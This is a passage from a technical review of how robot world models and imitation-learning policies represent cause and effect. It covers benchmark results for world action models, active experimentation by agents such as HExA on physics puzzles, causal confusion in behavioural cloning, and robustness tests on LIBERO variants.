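| LingBot-VA 2.0 | Yes | Guiding the next movements |
| Cosmos 3 policy | Optional | Showing the expected result of the chosen movements |
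| FastWAM and CSWAM | No | Shaping what the network learns in training |
| GR00T 2 and Praxis-1 | Not specified in the launch descriptions | Learning from video, at least in training |

NVIDIA planned to release GR00T 2's code and weights in December 2026, which should settle the question for that model.

The difference matters for causal reasoning because a robot that predicts the result of each candidate movement can compare them before it acts. FastWAM can't make that comparison explicitly, because it outputs only a movement. Its weights may still contain considerable knowledge about what actions do, as the recovery theorems would suggest for a sufficiently general agent.

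### New backgrounds and new tasks

CSWAM stands for "Causal Semantic World Action Model", but "causal" here refers to time order. The system adds a V-JEPA 2.1 encoder to FastWAM, which receives the current image and several earlier ones. During training, a separate part of the network learns to predict future features from this history. An attention mask stops the part that outputs movements from using future images.

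Liu, Zhu and colleagues trained both systems on 2,500 demonstrations of 50 simulated two-armed tasks in plain scenes, then tested them in scenes with randomised visual conditions:

| System | Pretrained on 5,000 hours of robot data? | Success in plain scenes | Success in randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | No | 63.68% | 1.82% |
| CSWAM | No | 78.48% | 9.36% |
| FastWAM | Yes | 76.68% | 10.16% |
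| CSWAM | Yes | 84.46% | 45.18% |

The rise from 10.16% to 45.18% depended on the pretraining, without which CSWAM reached only 9.36%. On real robots that sorted toys or folded towels in changed surroundings, average success rose from 27.5% to 70.0%, but CSWAM folded only 10% of towels in the hardest setting.

These tests mostly repeat the repainting half of a paired-intervention test, and such changes affect CSWAM much less than FastWAM. The tests don't include the other half, in which the weight changes. A network could improve on all of them just by having features that vary less with lighting and texture.

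A related result from *ST-WAM* (2026) supports that explanation. The paper found that when a scene looks unfamiliar, world action models tend to predict futures containing things from their training scenes. Adding features that vary less under visual changes raised the success rate on real robots from 25.8% to 61.5%.

LIBERO-Plus, another simulated benchmark, includes some changes that are not purely visual. When the camera moved, CSWAM scored 85.9% and FastWAM 16.4%. The improvement was far smaller when the robot's starting position changed, which requires different movements: CSWAM scored 52.1% and FastWAM 44.5%. The paper is inconsistent about whether CSWAM had the robot pretraining here, so part of each gap may come from extra data.

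New tasks cause a different failure. In *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained an inverse dynamics model, AoE, on 9,637 hours of robot data and then fixed its weights. AoE infers the robot's movement from two images, so the researchers could give it recorded or generated videos of a task and check whether the movements it inferred would work. The test tasks came from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and the video models had not trained on them.

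| Source of the robot's movements | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| Recorded movements, replayed directly | 72.3% |
| Recorded video, read by AoE | 57.0% |
| Video generated by Cosmos, read by AoE | 0.4% |
| Video generated by Wan2.2, read by AoE | 0.3% |
| Cosmos after extra training with the VITA loss | 51.7% |
| Wan2.2 after extra training with the VITA loss | 47.0% |

AoE could recover usable movements from recorded video, so the generated videos were the main problem. Even with 50 attempts at each task, success was at most 5.9%. The backgrounds were often plausible, but the gripper looked flat, had its fingers in impossible positions or appeared beside things that weren't in the scene. Ordinary video training does little to prevent these errors because the gripper fills so little of the picture. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, a 10 × 10 patch around the fingertips is 0.2% of the area.

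The VITA ("vision-to-action") loss penalises visual errors by their effect on the recovered movement. In simplified form, with D for AoE, o for the current image, o′ for the recorded next image, ô′ for the generated one and a for the true movement, it is

‖D(o, ô′) − D(o, o′)‖² + ‖D(o, ô′) − a‖²

A wrong shade on the wall adds almost nothing to this sum, while a misplaced finger adds a lot. AoE is used both in training and to read the videos, so some of the improvement could come from videos that suit AoE. But LingBot-VA, which chooses its own movements, also improved on LIBERO-Plus, from 35.1% to 47.2%, and FastWAM, which never generates video when it acts, improved from 51.5% to 55.9%.

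VITA mainly corrects how the generated video shows the robot's movement, and does less to correct how it shows objects responding. A video could show the robot pushing an object correctly but the object sliding incorrectly, and the test would still count a success, because the simulator determines how the object slides. The study therefore explains why these models fail on new tasks, but it does not establish that the corrected models predict the effects of actions.

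### Adding causal structure

Researchers who want a world model to represent causes usually start by giving each object its own variables. A single list of numbers for the whole scene mixes information about a red block, a blue block and the table. With separate variables, the model can learn one function for how a moving block affects a block it hits, and use it for every pair of blocks.

They then limit which variables can affect each other. A gripper and ten blocks make 110 ordered pairs in which one thing might move another, but a push that sends the red block into the blue one needs only two, gripper to red and red to blue. WhatIf would have the network select the active pairs for each action, since different pushes make different contacts. The network predicts no change for any object with no active connection, but this means that if it misses a contact, it also misses the effect of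 that contact.

A third addition is training on paired outcomes. A program saves the state of a simulator, runs one action, then restores the state and runs another with the same random seed. The two results differ only because of the action. Such pairs also make plans easier to compare. If the returns from two plans have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, testing both under the same conditions multiplies the number of simulations needed by 1 − ρ, which is a tenth when ρ = 0.9.

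Yang, Sun and Zhao also want the planner to limit the chance that changing its plan makes things worse. On heavy blocks, switching from a gentle push to a hard one raises the success rate by 40 percentage points on average, but how often the hard push fails where the gentle one would have worked depends on the assumption about U. If more force never hurts, this never happens, but in the worst case it happens in one push in five. The researchers prove that ordinary recordings can't be used to determine which assumption is right.

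In simulation, rerunning an episode with the same random seed but a different action shows what would have happened, but the result depends on how the programmer built randomness into the simulator. For ordinary recordings, WhatIf proposes a "round trip" in which the model predicts the result of another action, infers the hidden conditions from that prediction, and checks that they reproduce the original outcome.

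This check can't identify the right model either. In the paper's example, one model gives the outcome U for both actions, while another gives U for one and −U for the other. Both complete the round trip perfectly, so choosing between them requires assumptions about the mechanism.

WhatIf is so far only a design. The paper specifies simulators, comparison models and measurements, including separate tests for masses and frictions inside and outside the training range, but reports no results.

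Ding and colleagues did test their method, which adds a causal module to an existing world model. The module organises the compressed state into factors and learns a matrix A of how strongly each factor affects the others. A penalty keeps the graph free of loops:

tr(exp(A ∘ A)) − d = 0

Here A ∘ A squares every entry of A, d is the number of factors, and tr adds up the diagonal. The exponential combines all the powers of A ∘ A, and a diagonal entry of the k-th power is positive only if a loop of k arrows passes through that factor. The diagonal sum therefore equals d exactly when there are no loops. Ruling out loops is an awkward fit for the gravity test, because each body attracts the other two.

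The researchers added the module to eight world models in four simulated domains. In each test they changed part of the state, such as one body's position, and the model had to pick the resulting future from a set of candidates. Averages over the eight models, calculated from the paper's results, are as follows:

| Domain | Correct without the module | Correct with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Three bodies under gravity | 12.4% | 23.7% |
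| Chemistry | 25.0% | 28.3% |
| 2D shapes | 45.3% | 48.2% |
| 3D cubes | 25.8% | 26.9% |

The paper emphasises one model's improvement from 11.0% to 41.0% on the gravity test and an average relative gain of 102.5% on the same test. Across all 32 comparisons, 21 scores rose, 10 fell and one stayed the same. Each comparison used a single random seed, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

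Even the 41.0% is less impressive than it looks, because picking at random between the model's top two futures would have been right at least 45% of the time. The paper also reports the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct future, which was 0.689 for this model. An average that high is possible only if the correct future was in the top two at least 90% of the time.

A further experiment suggests that the causal module contributed little of the improvement. On the gravity test, one model scored 11.5% without the method, 31.0% with it, and 27.7% with only the causal module removed, so the module accounts for roughly a sixth of the gain. The paper's main results list 15.0% for the same type of model with the module, and the paper does not explain the difference. The researchers did not use any of the models to plan, so the better scores may not lead to better actions.

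### Structure or more varied data?

The strongest argument against built-in structure is that models can achieve a lot without it when trained on varied data. With task demonstrations only from plain scenes, FastWAM succeeded in 10.16% of randomised scenes. Adding 25,000 demonstrations from randomised scenes raised this to 91.8%, far above the 45.18% that CSWAM reached without such demonstrations. AoE's success with recorded video rose from 1.7% to 57.0% as its training data grew from 500 to 9,500 hours. 1X's *Evaluating Bits, not Atoms* reports that the company's world model evaluates robot policies more accurately as it trains on more of the robot's own attempts.

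NVIDIA compared two policies trained with the same recipe, data and amount of compute. The one that started from a basic version of Cosmos 3 succeeded 28.1% of the time on RoboLab, a robot benchmark. The one that started from a version already trained on actions from many domains succeeded 36.8% of the time. The comparison is at least as good evidence for varied action data as for the architecture, which NVIDIA credits.

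But more data helps only if it contains the right variation. In the example of the operator who lifts each block first, ten million recorded pushes would still make gentle pushes look better, while a few hundred random ones would correct the error. Human video has the same weakness, because people choose their movements partly by touch, which a camera doesn't record. None of these comparisons systematically varied mass or friction, so they provide little evidence about hidden properties.

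AoE offers some evidence that structure helps. It describes movement from the camera's viewpoint, and a separate calculation converts this into the robot's coordinates. A version that predicted the coordinates directly fitted the training data better but never succeeded on unseen tasks without further training, whereas AoE succeeded 29.2% of the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute this failure to its memorising coordinate conventions. The structure in AoE was geometric and well understood in advance. A learned causal graph is a harder case because the network may get the graph wrong.

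For most robots, the evidence favours collecting more varied actions before adding a causal graph. Comparing published systems won't show whether causal structure helps, because *OpenWAM* points out that world action models often differ in their video network, training signals and method of acting all at once. A fair test would train two models of equal size on the same pushes, only one of which represents objects separately with sparse connections between them, and then have both plan with blocks heavier than any in the training data.

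## How can an agent discover causes by acting?

A world model needs recordings in which the actions vary, and a robot can make those recordings itself. The robot can also answer questions by acting that it can't answer by observation alone.

### What watching leaves open

Bareinboim and colleagues (2022) proved this limit in general form, as the causal hierarchy theorem. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), the theorem shows that for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions or the answers to counterfactual questions. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains that for any causal model that correctly predicts every association, there is another that predicts the same associations but a different effect for some intervention.

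The two models of the painted blocks are such a pair, since both fit the robot's log but the paint is sticky in only one of them. Similarly, models that agree on the results of experiments can disagree about what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. This is why experiments with single pushes could not settle what a harder push would have done to the stuck block.

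The theorem concerns data alone, so knowledge of how the data arose can supply what the data lack. A robot's own actions are useful because its designers wrote the program that picks each push, so they can find out what the choice depended on.

Suppose the robot pushes red blocks hard and blue blocks gently. Its log will show hard pushes working 64% of the time and gentle ones 83%, which makes the gentle push look better. In fact the hard push works better on both colours:

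| Factory-painted block | Gentle push | Hard push |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Blue | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Average over all blocks | 0.55 | 0.80 |

In the log, the hard pushes were mostly on heavy blocks and the gentle pushes mostly on light ones. Since the robot records the colour, it can correct the mistake by trying both pushes on both colours. That would not be enough if a hidden factor influenced both the choice of push and the outcome, as weight did for the operator who lifted each block before choosing. Using a coin toss to choose each push avoids both problems.

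### Which push to try first

Random actions are safe to interpret but can be slow to teach anything. An agent can instead work out in advance how much it expects to learn from each experiment. One standard measure is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected gain from an experiment is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it.

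Take a block that somebody painted at random. It is heavy with probability 0.5, so the robot starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. A gentle push fails 45% of the time, and a failure raises the probability of "heavy" to 0.40/0.45 ≈ 0.89. A success lowers it to 0.10/0.55 ≈ 0.18. The expected gain is therefore

1 − (0.45 × H(0.89) + 0.55 × H(0.18)) ≈ 0.40 bits

| Experiment | Gain if the paint is random | Gain if the factory painted the block |
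|---|---|---|
| Look at the colour | 0 | 0.53 bits |
| Push gently | 0.40 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Push hard | 0.24 bits | 0.24 bits |

A hard push is more likely than a gentle one to move the block, but the robot learns less about the block's weight from it, because most heavy blocks would move too. Looking at the block's color is the best experiment if the factory painted it according to weight, but is useless if the color was chosen at random. The robot therefore needs some causal knowledge to choose a good experiment.

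The best experiment also depends on the question. Suppose the question is whether red paint grips the table, and the two models start out equally likely. Painting a random block red and pushing it gently gives the robot only about 0.06 bits of information, so it would have to paint a few dozen blocks.

This calculation covers only the hypotheses the agent has thought of. A robot that has never considered weight can't look for an experiment that reveals it.

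### Opening locks

OpenLock, which Edmonds and colleagues introduced in 2018, tests whether an agent can discover a hidden mechanism by experiment and then use what it learned on another mechanism. The agent faces a locked door and seven levers, some of which do nothing. In each attempt, it moves two levers and then tries the door. Three sequences open the door, and the agent has 30 attempts to find all three. In a "common cause" lock, one lever releases three others, any of which unlocks the door. In a "common effect" lock, any of three levers releases one other lever, which unlocks the door.

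There are 42 ordered pairs of different levers, so someone who tried pairs at random without repeating any would find all three solutions within 30 attempts about 35% of the time. The 80 people in the 2018 study did so 65% of the time. They could beat chance partly because they saw whether each lever moved.

*Grounding Before Generalizing* compared these people with four language models that received a text description of the room. The models then read the three solutions to an earlier lock and tried a new one of the same kind.

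| | Average attempts, first lock | Average attempts, after a similar lock |
|---|---|---|
| People (2018) | 20.7 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 |

Gemini was the only model whose improvement was statistically significant. Earlier experience cut the attempts people needed for their first solution from 9.0 to 5.0. No model found its first solution significantly faster, but after finding one, Gemini needed only 1.1 more attempts to find the second, down from 3.3. The paper concludes that the models lack a transferable idea of causal structure and have to work out each new room before they can use what they know.

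That conclusion may be too strong. A newcomer who knows that one lever releases three others still has to find out which lever it is. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020) also mentions that light grey levers were always locked in the original task, which nobody told the participants. People who had noticed this in earlier rooms would have known which levers to ignore, and would have found their first solution sooner without understanding the lock's structure.

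Vision was a clearer weakness for GPT-5.2. When it had only images of the room, its success rate fell from 100% to 39% on common-cause locks and from 67% to 10% on common-effect locks. Gemini still solved every lock.

*Dark, Beyond Deep* reports negative transfer in reinforcement-learning agents, meaning that practice on earlier locks made them worse at later ones. *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (2019) suggests that this happens because the levers change position from room to room, so an agent that learns which positions to push can't use that knowledge in the next room.

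### Learning from somebody else's experiments

An agent can also learn how to experiment. In *Causal reasoning from meta-reinforcement learning* (2019), Dasgupta and colleagues used meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error on many related problems so that it learns to adapt when given a new one. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues credit that work with showing that causal reasoning can emerge from such training without an explicit causal graph. Dasgupta's agents acted for themselves throughout training, whereas Lampinen and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn the same skill by imitating recordings of an expert.

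Each recording involved five variables linked by a randomly drawn causal graph. The expert set every variable once to see what changed, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The agent learned only to predict the expert's actions. In all the training graphs, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. In the test graphs, D was the strongest influence on E, and the agent had to do its own experiments and then maximise E.

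The agent achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's significantly more often than those of four simpler rules, which included repeating whichever action had produced the highest value and relying on correlations. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to test exactly those five, even when it had never seen that combination of variables before.

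This result bears on Pearl's argument that a system trained only to fit observed data can't get beyond association. Lampinen and colleagues reply that data a system receives passively can still come from experiments. Someone who reads a scientific paper, for example, sees experimental results without having run the experiments, and the text that language models learn from contains many such results. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Given four worked examples, it could apply an experimental strategy to a feature that had never mattered in them, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

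These results are consistent with the hierarchy theorem, because the recordings contained interventions and the agent made its own when given a new graph. A follow-up experiment confirmed that observing the new graph alone was not enough. The agent could also see the experiments the expert used to work out each graph. An expert who already knew the graph could have skipped them, leaving no strategy to copy. The graphs were small and had no loops, and setting a variable took a single command, so the study provides little evidence about how hard it is to experiment with a robot arm.

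### Unfamiliar laws

A language model trained on physics textbooks may seem to discover a law when it is only recalling it. *PhysGym*, by Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), varies how much the model can recall. Each of its 97 problems hides an equation inside a simulation. The agent chooses values for the inputs, some of which have no effect, and sees the output. It has to state the equation within a limited number of experiments.

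At the first of four levels, the agent gets a description of the system and meaningful variable names, so it could derive the answer without experimenting. The second level removes the description of the system, the third removes the meanings of the variables, and the fourth replaces names like "mass" with labels like "var_1". The equation stays the same, so a drop in score between levels shows how much the agent relied on what it already knew.

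*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 22 simulated worlds with altered physical laws, which include features such as invisible particles or a force that periodically reverses. An agent places particles, watches them move, and then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts their motion. To pass, it needs both an accurate program and an explanation that scores at least 0.9 out of 1.

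Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% within five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 36% within five attempts, although its predictions were more accurate on average than Claude's. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust that law's parameters, which can produce good predictions from the wrong mechanism, as with the planetary orbits.

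They also replaced the agents' chosen experiments with random ones. Both leading models did better with their own experiments, while the open-source models did about equally well either way, which suggests they gained little from choosing. Even the leading models often failed because they had not experimented enough. In one case, the agent measured at too few points in time to notice that the force was changing.

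### A catapult and a list of lessons

An agent that forgets its results has to rediscover the same mechanism on every new task. Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, or HExA, which they tested mainly in Interphyre, a set of simulated two-dimensional puzzles. The agent chooses the size and position of a red ball, which the simulator then releases. In the catapult puzzle, the ball has to hit a lever so that a green ball flies to a target. Every instance has a different layout.

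HExA leaves the language model's weights unchanged and stores what it learns as text in a "skill bank". It works in rounds of three puzzles:

1. The model receives the most useful entries in the bank.
2. It makes up to 25 tool calls per puzzle. It can inspect the scene, run all or part of a simulation, trace the green ball or list the collisions.
3. A language model compares the successful and failed attempts, then adds, merges, corrects or deletes entries.

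A skill entry states a principle, when to apply it and which puzzles support it. It scores higher if the attempts it is based on succeeded quickly. A mistake entry records what went wrong, the likely cause and a correction. The system also saves correct steps from attempts that failed.

One catapult puzzle shows how the agent uses these entries. According to the bank, dropping the ball from a height of −0.5 gives the longest throw, and changing the height by 0.25 moves the landing point by an estimated 1.5 to 2 units. The target was at 3.50, and a drop from −0.5 sent the green ball too far, to 4.78. The agent raised the drop height to 0.0, which should have shortened the throw by three or four units, but the green ball landed behind the catapult, at −0.92. The agent then followed another entry, on sudden jumps like this, and tried the midpoint. With a drop from −0.25, the green ball landed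 at 3.29, close enough for the agent to commit to that height, and it solved the puzzle after six steps.

Chandra and colleagues then fixed the bank and tested it on 50 new layouts of each of the two hardest puzzles. They compared HExA with an agent that could not experiment, one that experimented but remembered nothing between puzzles, and one that retrieved transcripts of its earlier attempts:

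| Model and puzzle | No experiments | Experiments, no memory | Experiments and transcripts | HExA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, catapult | 0% | 11.0% | 62.9% | 82.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, pass the parcel | 0% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 96.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, catapult | 0% | 92% | – | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, pass the parcel | 6% | 56% | – | 76% |

GPT-6 Astra fails on these tasks only when it can't experiment, although the paper's abstract describes it simply as failing. When it could experiment but had no skill bank, it solved 92% of the catapult puzzles. Adding the bank mainly cut the average number of turns on those puzzles, from 14.9 to 6.3.

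Sonnet needed both the bank and new experiments. With the bank but no tools, it solved 16% of the catapult puzzles and 22% of the others on the first try. Letting it reason over 25 turns raised these rates to 42% and 48%. When it could try up to 25 placements and learned only whether each had worked, it solved 90% of each type. On the catapult puzzles, detailed traces of the motion therefore added little or nothing to knowing whether a placement had worked.

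The content of the bank mattered too. On another puzzle, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved 50.0% with the bank for that puzzle, 12.0% with an empty one and 9.3% with skills from a different puzzle. But general lessons carried over when the system rewrote them for the new task. Skills from three easier puzzles raised Sonnet's score on the catapult puzzle from 11% to 44% before it had practised on it.

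HExA also raised Claude Sonnet 5's explanation score on one *DiscoverPhysics* world from 0.58 to 0.92. The hidden law in that world was the same in training and testing, and only the measurement noise changed. Because the bank could have stored the law, the result is evidence that HExA retains discoveries well, but little evidence of how fast it would discover another law.

### When a trial breaks something

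An Interphyre attempt counts as a success if any simulated placement works, no matter how many failed before it. A robot that gets only one try can't practice on the real objects, so Sonnet's success rates of 16% and 22% are a better guide to its chances than 82.7% and 96.0%.

Interphyre can also save a throw in mid-air and run it again with one change, which is impossible with a real throw. In one catapult layout, removing a black ball made the throw fail, while using a smaller red ball made no difference. In another layout, it was the other way round.

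Real trials also change the things they test. Suppose that half of the light blocks fall off the table and break when the robot pushes them hard. If it pushes every block hard, it breaks a quarter of them. If it pushes gently first, and hard only when the block stays put, the hard push reaches just one light block in ten:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025

Breakages fall from 25% to 2.5%, but the robot makes an average of 0.45 extra pushes per block. In general, the robot can decide whether a test is worthwhile by subtracting the expected damage from the value of what it would learn. But some properties can't be tested gently. The robot can drop a glass to find out whether it survives a fall, but if it doesn't, the glass is destroyed. Testing a cheaper glass first helps only if both glasses break in the same way, and assuming that they do is a guess about a hidden property.

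Physical trials also take time. Building Sonnet's catapult bank took 56 puzzles and, judging by the reported averages, between 700 and 800 tool calls. If each call were a real trial that took two minutes to run and reset, one type of puzzle would take about 24 hours. An irreversible step could cause a longer delay, because a block that falls on the floor may stop the session until a person picks it up.

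The methods in this section reduce the number of real trials. Lampinen and colleagues' agent learns its strategy from recorded experiments and then tests only the relevant variables. HExA reuses earlier lessons, rejects impossible placements before simulating them, and can run a 1.5-second simulation to see what the ball will hit first. A robot could make such checks in a digital twin of its workspace, as some planners do, although errors in the twin's mass or friction values can lead the robot to choose the wrong push.

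Rewards designed for simulation also need to change when an agent handles real objects. In Interphyre, HExA gives a failed attempt a score of −0.75 if it took fewer than ten turns and −0.50 if it took more, because a longer attempt provides more evidence to learn from. With real glasses, the same rule would give a higher score to an agent that broke more of them before giving up.

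## What do robots trained on demonstrations learn about cause and effect?

A robot can avoid many costly trials if people show it what to do. In imitation learning, a person performs a task while sensors record the scene and the person's movements, and a network learns to produce the same movements in the same situations. The simplest form is behavioural cloning, which adjusts the policy π to reduce its average squared error on the recordings:

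average of ‖π(o) − a‖²

Here o is a recorded observation and a is what the demonstrator did at that moment. Most vision-language-action models learn to move this way. The recordings contain the demonstrator's actions but not the reasons for them, so a policy can make this error small by relying on cues that weren't the demonstrator's reasons for acting.

### A light on the dashboard

A policy trained on demonstrations can come to rely on something that accompanies the right action without being a reason for it, a mistake called causal confusion. The best-known example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other's have the dashboard covered. The network shown the dashboard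 learns to brake when the light is on and drives badly, while the other learns to brake for pedestrians.

Suppose the recording has 1,000 frames. The driver brakes ten times, for 20 frames each time, and the light in each frame shows whether the brake was on one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong for one frame each time the driver starts or stops braking, so it matches the driver in 98% of frames. A policy that looks for pedestrians but misjudges 3% of frames matches the driver in only 97%. On the road, though, a car following the light rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

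Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the problem, since the light and braking are correlated there too. Rewiring the light to stay on would reveal it, because a robot that relies on the light would brake more often than before, but the human driver wouldn't. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, predicting the expert's actions correctly after such interventions requires learning which inputs cause those actions.

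They also tested the effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games by letting the policy observe the previous action as well. Policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra information predicted the expert's moves better but played worse. They cite an earlier simulated driving experiment with a similar result. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far. It also averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, although the number of collisions varied widely.

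Some researchers deny that causal confusion is the real problem. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), one earlier paper attributed the failures to feedback-driven covariate shift, in which a policy's own actions lead it into situations that the demonstrations rarely covered. But the two driving policies had the same design and both were exposed to the consequences of their own mistakes, so only the extra input can explain why one did worse. However, the recording of 1,000 frames contains ten in which the driver brakes with the light off, and thousands more like them would probably teach the policy to ignore the light. Both explanations therefore fit the car example. Causal confusion suggests removing the misleading input, while covariate shift suggests collecting demonstrations of the missing situations.

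### Remedies from 2019 to 2025

DAgger, an older method, collects the situations missing from the demonstrations. The policy drives, and an expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached. This works in general but takes a lot of the expert's time.

De Haan and colleagues look for the misleading input instead:

1. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, and tell it which ones are on. With n inputs, this gives 2ⁿ policies in a single network.
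2. They either run some of these policies and record the rewards, or find the situations where the policies disagree most and ask an expert about those.
3. They estimate how much each input helps or harms, and keep the best subset.

Thirty inputs have over a billion subsets, but the third step estimates only 30 numbers by assuming that each input's contribution is roughly independent of the others. The researchers report that their method needed orders of magnitude fewer expert answers than DAgger.

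Later methods replaced some of this search with prior knowledge. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading input is the previous action, so it needs no trials. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find which inputs to hide. On two simple control tasks, its policy performed nearly as well as one from which researchers had removed the misleading inputs by hand. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look, on the assumption that they look at what matters.

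Researchers developed these remedies on small networks and simple simulations, so the remedies are now mostly of historical interest, but the problem remains. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, from November 2026, lists several cases, including a driving policy that learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and notes that no fix designed for one case has been shown to work on another. In the paper's own system, part of the network can match part of its target exactly by copying an input, so no amount of data removes the shortcut. Learning from people's preferences doesn't avoid the problem either. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes three robot tasks in which a learned reward relied on the wrong features even after people had compared many pairs of attempts.

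### What the demonstrator felt

In the driving example, the robot could see a dashboard light that the driver didn't use. The opposite problem occurs when the demonstrator relies on something the robot can't observe, such as the weight of the blocks, which the operator felt by lifting each one before pushing only the heavy ones hard.

Suppose this operator repeats the same push until the block moves. A network trained on these recordings can remember its own earlier actions but can't tell how much a block weighs. For a new block it can only match the overall frequencies, so it starts with a gentle push half of the time. Suppose the block doesn't move. In the recordings, every gentle push was on a light block, including the ones that failed, so

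P(heavy | gentle, did not move) = 0

The network therefore continues to push gently. But it chose the push without feeling the block, so the choice is no evidence about weight. The right calculation treats the push as an intervention, and gives the same result as for the randomly painted block:

P(heavy | do(gentle), did not move) ≈ 0.89

Suppose a robot learns to push blocks by copying people who knew each block's weight and pushed gently only when it was light. If the robot pushes a block gently and it doesn't move, the block is probably heavy, and the robot should push harder. But the robot may treat its own gentle push as evidence that the block is light, and keep pushing gently. If each push has an independent chance of success, a heavy block takes an average of five gentle pushes but fewer than two hard ones. Pedro Ortega and colleagues, who called this error a delusion, showed in 2021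 that a model avoids it by treating its own actions as interventions, so that the choice of a gentle push is not evidence about the block's weight.

More demonstrations of the same kind won't help, because the network already matches them perfectly. Recording what the operator felt would help, as it would for a world model, provided the robot has the same sensor. Alternatively, someone who knows which blocks are heavy can correct the robot during its own trials. When the robot pushes a heavy block gently and fails, a situation missing from the demonstrations, the correction is to push hard.

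Recording equipment affects how much demonstrators know. The robotics company Generalist notes that remote control usually gives operators no sense of force, which makes their movements slower and less fluid. Generalist instead records people wearing devices on their hands. People who can feel an object will handle it better, but they may rely more on touch.

### Moving the bottle

Vision-language-action models have learned from far more data than the small networks in these studies, but many of their tests hardly differ from their training. In LIBERO, the test tasks have the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals as the training tasks. The objects' starting positions differ only slightly, so moving to the bottle is nearly the same movement as moving to where the bottle usually stands. In a similar example from *CIVIL* (2025), a cup always stands beside a bowl during training,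 so the robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes and tested OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀.₅, which all had success rates above 90% on the standard tasks. When they moved the target object by more than 0.2 simulator units, OpenVLA and π₀ stopped succeeding. π₀.₅, the strongest of the three, kept succeeding up to about 0.4. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they took the bottle away, the gripper closed on air. An instruction of random letters produced nearly the same movement as the real instruction.

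Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models replay memorised movements, but *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that this conclusion is too strong. Success fell almost to zero when every camera was blacked out, so the models do depend on what they see. When only the main camera was blacked out and the wrist camera still worked, three models succeeded between 43.0% and 67.3% of the time.

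Their benchmark has 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks. The table shows success rates for π₀ and for OpenVLA-OFT, before and after the researchers trained it further on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations:

| Change | What it affects | π₀ | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.2% | 97.6% | – |
| Background | Appearance | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Lighting | Appearance | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% |
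| Image noise | Appearance | 79.0% | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Camera position | Appearance | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Reworded instruction | Wording | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Extra or moved objects | Partly appearance, partly the movement needed | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Arm's starting pose | The movement needed | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% |

None of these changes alters the causal structure of the task, meaning which variables affect which. A gripper lifts a bottle by the same mechanism wherever the bottle stands. New lighting or a new camera position changes only the image, so the old movement would still work. Moving the bottle or the arm changes the value of a variable that the outcome depends on, so the robot needs a different movement.

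The scores don't fit this distinction neatly. Moving the camera changes nothing physical, but it reduced π₀'s success rate to 13.8% because of a failure of vision. Varied training nearly solved that problem, but OpenVLA-OFT still failed more than two thirds of the time when the arm started in a new pose.

LIBERO-PRO also changes object sizes and classifies size as a non-essential visual attribute. This is a mistake from a causal point of view, because size can determine whether an object fits in the gripper. Neither benchmark lists weight or friction among its changes, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a policy can handle hidden properties like these.

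The instruction tests show that a policy can appear to understand language when it is relying on a shortcut. OpenVLA-OFT scored almost as well with reworded instructions as with the originals, but its success on one of the four sets of tasks also hardly changed when Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. When they told it to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero, and the models they tested usually carried out the original task. If a scene always comes with the same instruction in training, a policy can perform just as well there without using the words.

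### Newer tests

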